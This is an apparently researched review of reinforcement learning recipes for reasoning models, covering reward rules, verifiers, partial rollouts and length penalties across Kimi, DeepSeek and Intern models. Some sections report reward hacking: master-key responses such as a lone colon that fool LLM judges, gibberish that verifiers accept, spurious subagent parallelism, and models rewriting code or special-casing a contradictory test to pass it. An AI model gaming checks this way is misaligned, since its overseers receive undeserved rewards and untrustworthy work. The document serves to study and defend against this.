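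For general question-answering tasks, the team asked a model to guess each answer without any chain of thought, and removed the question if the model got it right within eight attempts. If guesses are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of removal is $1-(1-p)^8$. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of sixteen guesses during training would earn a reward if the question stayed in.

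| Success chance per guess | Chance of removal | Chance of a reward in 16 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |

The filter works well against questions with three or four plausible answers but poorly against those with twenty. This is consistent with the team's statement that eight attempts remove the majority of easily hacked prompts. The real removal rates may be lower than the table suggests, because a model's guesses are not independent and it may repeat the same wrong answer in all eight attempts. The filter also removes questions that are easy enough to answer without written reasoning, but the policy would have learned little from those.

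A guessable question that gets past the filter does limited damage. If guesses are right 5 per cent of the time, guessing earns an average reward of 0.05, so it beats honest reasoning only on questions where reasoning succeeds less often. A phrase that always fools the judge is far more dangerous, because it earns the full reward on every question.

### DeepSeek's rules

DeepSeek-AI used rules instead of a neural reward model to score answers in its reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the team explains that a policy may hack a neural reward model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline. R1-Zero had to give its final mathematical answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. For code, a compiler ran the model's programs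 against test cases. The model was also rewarded for placing its reasoning between tags.

This applies to only part of R1's post-training, though the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) extends it to every stage. When selecting data for fine-tuning, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare some answers with reference answers, and in the final round of reinforcement learning it used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 reports hacking of the helpfulness model, whose reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps.

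Moonshot's maths judge only checks whether an answer matches a reference answer, while a helpfulness model has no reference answer. DeepSeek's experience with a helpfulness model is therefore weak evidence against Moonshot's choice. Attacks on verifiers that also compare answers with a reference are more informative.

### Fooling a verifier

Rules have flaws too, because they reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured the recall of several rule-based verifiers, meaning the share of correct answers that each one accepts. The answers came from an open 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset with varied and loosely structured answers, recall fell below 0.6. A policy trained on such data with those rules would receive 0 for more than two in five of its correct answers.

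Model-based verifiers did better on fixed sets of responses but were easy to hack in reinforcement learning. The policy learned to produce patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, some as simple as a single bracket or a run of gibberish, and its training reward rose without a matching gain in correctness. Fine-tuning a verifier for the task could make it easier to hack even when it raised accuracy on fixed responses. The researchers also found that verifiers that reason in words were easier to fool than those that output a verdict directly. If that holds for larger models, the k1.5 team's choice of a chain-of-thought judge may have made scoring more accurate but less robust.

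The study also used hybrid verifiers, which apply a rule first and then use a model to check only the answers that the rule rejects. This saves computation and recovers correct answers written in unusual forms. But it offers little protection against hacking, because a meaningless answer fails the rule and is then passed to the model, which can wrongly accept it.

A very short response can fool an LLM judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on "master keys", responses that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". Judges accepted as many as 80 per cent of these responses, depending on the judge and the dataset. The researchers found the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed into short openers like these.

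The remedy was to train a judge on extra examples containing only a response's opening words, labelled as incorrect. The 32-billion-parameter version, Master-RM, resisted the master keys and reached 95.15 and 86.80 per cent accuracy on two public tests of verifiers, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. These results make a good case for including deliberate attacks in a judge's training data, but they don't show that the judge would withstand a policy that could find new weaknesses over thousands of updates.

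Rule-based rewards do not rule out cheating either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The survey reasonably calls the comparison suggestive. The two models share a base, but V3 was fine-tuned differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to R1-Zero's rewards alone.

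### Rewards in K2, K2.5 and K3

Later Kimi models trained on many tasks without a single right answer, which gave the policy more judges to exploit. For complicated instructions, the *Kimi K2* (2025) report describes using code to verify measurable requirements, such as length, and a language model to judge the rest. A separate "hack-check layer" checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another judge model checks each sentence for factual claims that the context does not support.

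For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 compared pairs of its own responses using written rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, two of the rules forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good response. Either could sway a judge without improving the answer.

The rubrics guard against one kind of undeserved reward but may have created another, for sounding sure. The team acknowledges that the rubrics favour confident answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", so K2 may overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous.

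Throughout training, the team also updated K2's judge on the policy's latest responses to problems with verifiable answers, so that the judge's standards would keep pace with the policy. This addresses the main weakness of a spot check, which covers only the responses the policy was writing at the time. But the updates relied on tasks such as mathematics, and *Kimi K2* doesn't measure how well what the judge learned carries over to judging an essay. The judge and the policy are also versions of the same model, so they may share blind spots.

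*Kimi K2.5* still uses rule-based rewards for reasoning and agentic tasks with verifiable solutions. It also uses generative reward models, which grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of generated documents. The team applies several alternative rubrics, suited to different contexts, to keep the policy from exploiting the quirks of a single one. The idea is plausible, but the team reports no comparison with a single rubric.

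K2.5 also provides a concrete example of reward hacking. The model can act as an orchestrator that splits a task among subagents, which are copies of earlier models working in parallel. Its reward during this training was

$$r_{\text{PARL}}=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the whole task. The team added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to settle into doing everything with a single agent. But an orchestrator can collect that reward by launching many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, a behaviour that the team calls "spurious parallelism". The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

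An orchestrator could in principle exploit $r_{\text{finish}}$ too, by assigning trivial subtasks. The team lowered $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only success on the task counted. It also limited the steps on the longest parallel branch of each stage, summed over all stages, rather than the total number of steps. Under that limit, extra subagents help only if they shorten the longest branch.

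The abstract of *Kimi K3* doesn't mention reward models or defences against reward hacking, but an outside study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), tested how the finished model behaves. Researchers gave models a coding task with a test that contradicted the written specification. K3 rewrote its solution to pass the test, against the specification, in 83 of 120 runs. In 70 of those 83, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs by adding a special case for the contradictory test. K3 never chose a shortcut in the 200 written dilemmas the researchers posed to it.

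The researchers added both models after registering their study plan and treat the pooled results only as a check on the main ones. The experiment also cannot trace K3's behaviour to any particular reward in its training. It does show that a reward based only on tests would give a 1 to all 83 solutions that broke the specification, with or without the explanation, and a 0 to a solution that followed the specification, because that solution would fail the test.

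## Why do the responses grow longer, and how does the recipe handle it?

During reinforcement learning, k1.5's responses became much longer. The Kimi Team wanted some of this growth because accuracy rose with it, but long responses take a lot of compute to train on and to serve.

The clearest data in *Kimi k1.5* come from a much smaller in-house model, which the team trained on mathematics problems for about 150 iterations. Response length and accuracy rose together, and length rose faster on the harder tests. In straight-line fits of accuracy against average length, each extra 1,000 tokens corresponded to about 3.4 more percentage points on AIME 2024 and 4.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.4 on MATH-500.

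These lines show accuracy and response length rising together during training, but they don't prove that the extra tokens caused the gains. The closest test is to compare the full model with a version of k1.5 that Moonshot trained to answer briefly. The brief version scored 94.6 per cent on MATH-500, against 96.2 for the full model, and 60.8 against 77.5 on AIME 2024. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in their training, but it suggests that much of the long reasoning was unnecessary on MATH-500, while a good deal of it helped on AIME.

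To test whether longer reasoning can replace a larger model, the team also trained two models of different sizes on the same data and measured accuracy and response length at every checkpoint. The larger model started out ahead, but the smaller one reached comparable accuracy by writing longer responses. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 8.1 points per 1,000 additional tokens for the larger model and 5.9 for the smaller one. On MATH-500, it rose by 2.0 points for the larger model and 2.45 for the smaller one, perhaps because the larger model had less room to improve.

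A larger model can generate fewer tokens and still use more computation, because each token requires more. If the small model had a quarter of the parameters and needed twice the tokens, it would use roughly half the computation. Moonshot did not disclose the models' sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual difference. The team recommends a large model with a long context for the best possible results, and suggests considering a smaller model with a long context when computation at inference is limited.

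### The length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek's R1-Zero also wrote longer and longer responses, and GRPO's formula may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed to the formula's division by response length. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, GRPO spreads the same total penalty over each, so each token of the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much. Among correct answers, each token of a shorter one is reinforced more strongly. Together, these effects push the model towards short correct answers and long wrong ones.

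The k1.5 loss has no such division, so at the start of an iteration every token of a response gets the full advantage, whatever the response's length. If Moonshot's code matches its published formula, this bias cannot be the only cause of growth, because k1.5's responses grew too.

Responses also grow longer for a more basic reason that applies to both recipes. If responses that check their work are right more often than those that don't, they score above the average for their problem, and training makes checking more common. The correctness reward also ignores length, so training still favors a habit that adds 2,000 tokens and raises the success rate by one percentage point, and the reward doesn't penalize a useless habit that accompanies a useful one.

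### Partial rollouts

Long responses also slow down training. An iteration that waits for every response can't finish until the longest one is done. If most responses are 3,000 tokens long and one is 30,000, most of the hardware could be idle for nine tenths of the generation phase.

Moonshot's solution was the partial rollout, which limits how many tokens a response can gain in one iteration. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, for example, a 30,000-token response takes four iterations. Between iterations, the unfinished text stays in a replay buffer, a store of rollouts for training, and the model later continues from where it stopped. Other workers can start on new problems in the meantime. The software also detects repetitive responses and ends them early, and the team can add a penalty for them.

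The drawback is that some of the training data is stale. When the response in the example is finished, only its last 6,000 tokens come from the current policy, and the first 8,000 come from a policy three versions old. The k1.5 update still compares the trained policy with a single reference policy, as if that policy had generated the entire response. The squared loss tolerates off-policy data, but the formula has no term for which policy generated each segment.

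The team says it can leave some segments out of the loss but doesn't specify which. Leaving out the three old segments would remove the stale tokens from the update, but also 80 per cent of the response. That includes the opening choice of approach, which may have decided whether the answer was right.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report on a model for scientific work, describes a more explicit correction. Its system pauses all unfinished responses once enough others are complete to fill a training batch. For every token, it stores which policy version generated it and the probability that version gave it. During training, it weights each token's gradient by the same token ratio $\rho$ that GRPO uses, with the stored probability as the denominator, and clips the weight to a fixed range. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it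 0.1, its gradient gets a weight of 0.5, provided that is within the range. Clipping keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the update, but unlike PPO's clipping, it still lets tokens with ratios outside the range contribute.

The system also discards any response whose oldest segment is more than three policy updates old. If the policy is updated once per iteration and a response grows by up to 8,000 tokens each time, the 30,000-token response would be kept, but a 33,000-token one would be discarded. This limit keeps the data fresher but risks losing the longest responses.

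*Intern-S2-Preview* also corrects for the mismatch between generation and training software that led Moonshot to add token clipping in K2.5. That clipping could also catch stale tokens from partial rollouts, but only if the old probability in its ratio comes from the policy that generated each token.

Moonshot kept partial rollouts for *Kimi K2*, where a single task can involve many rounds of tool use. Pausing a rollout is harder in this setting because any files and running programs must still be there when the model resumes. For K3, the company built a sandbox that saves the virtual machine's state in 133 milliseconds and restores it in 49, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

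### The length penalty

Partial rollouts make long responses affordable in training but do nothing to shorten them. The Kimi Team called the excess "overthinking" and added a length term to the reward. For response $i$ in a group of answers to the same problem, let

$$\lambda_i = 0.5-\frac{\mathrm{len}(i)-\mathrm{min\_len}}{\mathrm{max\_len}-\mathrm{min\_len}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the group. The shortest response has $\lambda_i=0.5$ and the longest −0.5. A correct response receives $\lambda_i$. A wrong one receives $\min(0,\lambda_i)$, so it can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. The team multiplies this term by a weight, here called $w$, and adds it to the correctness reward. If all the responses have the same length, the term is zero.

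Take four responses to one problem:

| Response | Length term | Total reward | Advantage, $w=0$ | Advantage, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, correct | 0.5 | $1+0.5w$ | +0.50 | +1.06 |
| 2,000 tokens, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 4,000 tokens, correct | −0.25 | $1-0.25w$ | +0.50 | +0.31 |
| 5,000 tokens, wrong | −0.5 | $-0.5w$ | −0.50 | −0.94 |

With $w=1$, both correct answers still score above average, but the short one gets more than three times as much reinforcement as the long one.

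The weight $w$ matters a great deal, but Moonshot did not disclose it. A correct answer that is also the longest in its group receives a reward of $1-0.5w$, while a short wrong one receives 0. A correct answer is therefore certain to score higher than a wrong one only if $w$ is below 2. If all four responses had been correct, the two longest would have scored below the average at any positive $w$, so training would have discouraged them. That is reasonable on an easy problem, where the extra tokens achieved nothing.

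One weakness of the formula is that its scale depends only on the shortest and longest responses. If these are correct answers of 5,000 and 5,010 tokens, their rewards differ by $w$, just as they would at 5,000 and 15,000. So when responses are nearly equal in length, the length term mostly rewards chance differences. An outlier has the opposite effect and shrinks the differences among the other responses. Adding a fifth response of 41,000 tokens to the table reduces the gap in the length term between the two correct answers, of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, from 0.75 to 0.075. Nearly all of the pressure to be shorter then falls on the outlier.

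Problems that the model cannot solve are a more serious concern. If all four answers were wrong, the correctness reward would give no signal, but the length terms would be 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5. The two shortest answers would score above average, so training would make them more likely. These may be the problems that need longer reasoning, and prioritised sampling selects them most often.

This could explain why the Kimi Team found in preliminary experiments that the penalty may slow early training, when a weak model fails often. The team therefore trained without the penalty at first, then applied it at a constant weight for the rest of the run. The team calls this a gradual warm-up, but it turns the penalty on in a single step and does not specify when.

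*Intern-S2-Preview* avoids the problem by excluding wrong answers from its length adjustment, which applies only when the share of above-average responses to a question is high enough. Among those responses, it gives shorter ones more weight and longer ones less, but a long correct answer keeps a positive advantage. In a comparison on a 35-billion-parameter model, the adjustment made outputs substantially shorter, with similar reward curves. The adjustment still measures length relative to the shortest and longest successful responses, so it has the same problem of scale.

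An independent experiment found much smaller reductions in length. *The Halt Vector* (2026) compared a simple length penalty with several schemes that gave each problem its own token budget, all with a 16,000-token cap. Accuracy held steady, but responses became at most 6 per cent shorter, and the simple penalty did better than every budget scheme. Training mostly removed the longest responses and left the typical length unchanged.

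The researchers blame credit assignment, because a single reward gives the model little information about where it should have stopped. If that is right, the weakness comes from the same choice that let Moonshot omit a value function. However, the experiment tested length penalties in general rather than Moonshot's full recipe, and Moonshot later reported larger savings with budgets on a model that wrote much longer responses.

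### Four ways to a shorter model

The Kimi Team also compared four methods for long2short, its name for transferring the ability of a finished long-CoT model to one that answers briefly.

Model merging takes the least compute, because the team only averaged the weights of a long-CoT model and a short-CoT model, with no further training. In shortest rejection sampling, the model answered each question eight times, and the team fine-tuned it on the shortest correct answer.

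The third method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer one over the other. The preferred response was again the shortest correct one. The rejected responses were longer wrong answers, and correct answers at least 1.5 times as long. Because the preferred response was always the shorter one, a model could satisfy every pair by learning to be brief, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

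The fourth method was long2short reinforcement learning. After normal training, the team picked a model with a good balance between accuracy and length, then trained it in a second phase with the length penalty switched on. In this phase they also sharply reduced the maximum response length, which penalises overlong responses even when they might have been correct.

Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the tokens used. The resulting model averaged 3,272 tokens per response on AIME 2024 and scored 60.8 per cent over eight runs. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the other short-CoT models in Moonshot's comparison, scored 39.2, and GPT-4o scored 9.3. A version of k1.5 with even shorter responses reached 88.2 per cent on MATH-500 with about as many tokens as ordinary short-CoT models. Reinforcement learning ranked first because it is the only method that keeps scoring the model's own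 new responses, including short wrong ones, as the model learns to be brief. However, it requires an extra phase of training, while merging takes almost no computation.

### From penalties to budgets

For K2, Moonshot replaced relative length penalties with fixed token budgets. The system cut off and penalised any response that exceeded the limit for its type of task. The team reasoned that, outside reasoning tasks, longer responses often aren't worth the extra computation. A fixed limit also removes the problem of scale, since a difference of ten tokens doesn't matter unless it puts a response over the limit.

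Models trained under fixed token budgets often still cut their reasoning short on hard problems when later given more tokens. *Kimi K2.5* calls this side effect "length-overfitting".

The team's answer was Toggle, a method that alternates between two kinds of training every $m$ iterations. In one phase, the model can write up to the normal maximum and earns the ordinary reward $r$. In the other, a correct response $y$ to problem $x$ keeps its reward only if

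$$\text{mean accuracy on } x < a \quad\text{or}\quad |y|\le \mathrm{budget}(x)$$

where $a$ is an accuracy threshold. The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses, which the team measures once at the start of training and then keeps fixed.

Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and the budget for the problem in the table is 3,000 tokens. Two of the four answers are correct, so the budget applies, and the correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0. If it had been the only correct answer, accuracy would have been 0.25 and it would have kept its full reward. If every answer is wrong, they all earn 0 regardless of length, so Toggle never reinforces short wrong answers, whereas the k1.5 penalty can. But Toggle is harsher than that penalty on problems the model usually solves, because a correct answer just over budget earns the same reward as a wrong one.

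When the team tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, it shortened output by 25 to 30 per cent on average with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer, which is good evidence that a sizeable part of the earlier output was unnecessary. Output also became shorter on general-knowledge and science tests when the team trained only on mathematics and programming.

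K2.5 itself used fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of seven benchmarks and scored higher on all seven. On AIME 2025, it scored 96.1 per cent with an average of about 25,000 tokens, while K2 Thinking scored 94.5 per cent with about 30,000. Other changes to the model may have contributed to these improvements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0 per cent with about 15,000 tokens, which suggests there was room for further savings, although the two models may divide text into tokens differently.

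K3 users can partly control how long the model reasons. Moonshot AI's developer documentation page *use reasoning effort* lists three settings, "low", "high" and "max", with "max" as the default. Neurohive reports that in training for these settings, each problem had a token budget, and any response over it received a reward of −1. Moonshot first trained a version with large budgets, then gradually lowered a multiplier on the budgets to produce versions that use fewer tokens.

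If a wrong answer within the budget still earns 0, this rule scores a guess within the budget above a correct answer that exceeds it. That suits a low-effort setting, where the user has asked for speed. The order of training may also help prevent length-overfitting, because the high-budget version is trained before the budget is tightened and later serves as one of the teachers for the final model.

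DeepSeek has also adopted adjustable effort, but implements it differently. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for reasoning tokens, up to a cap, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. There is no hard budget, so a response can continue if the likely gain in reward exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens.
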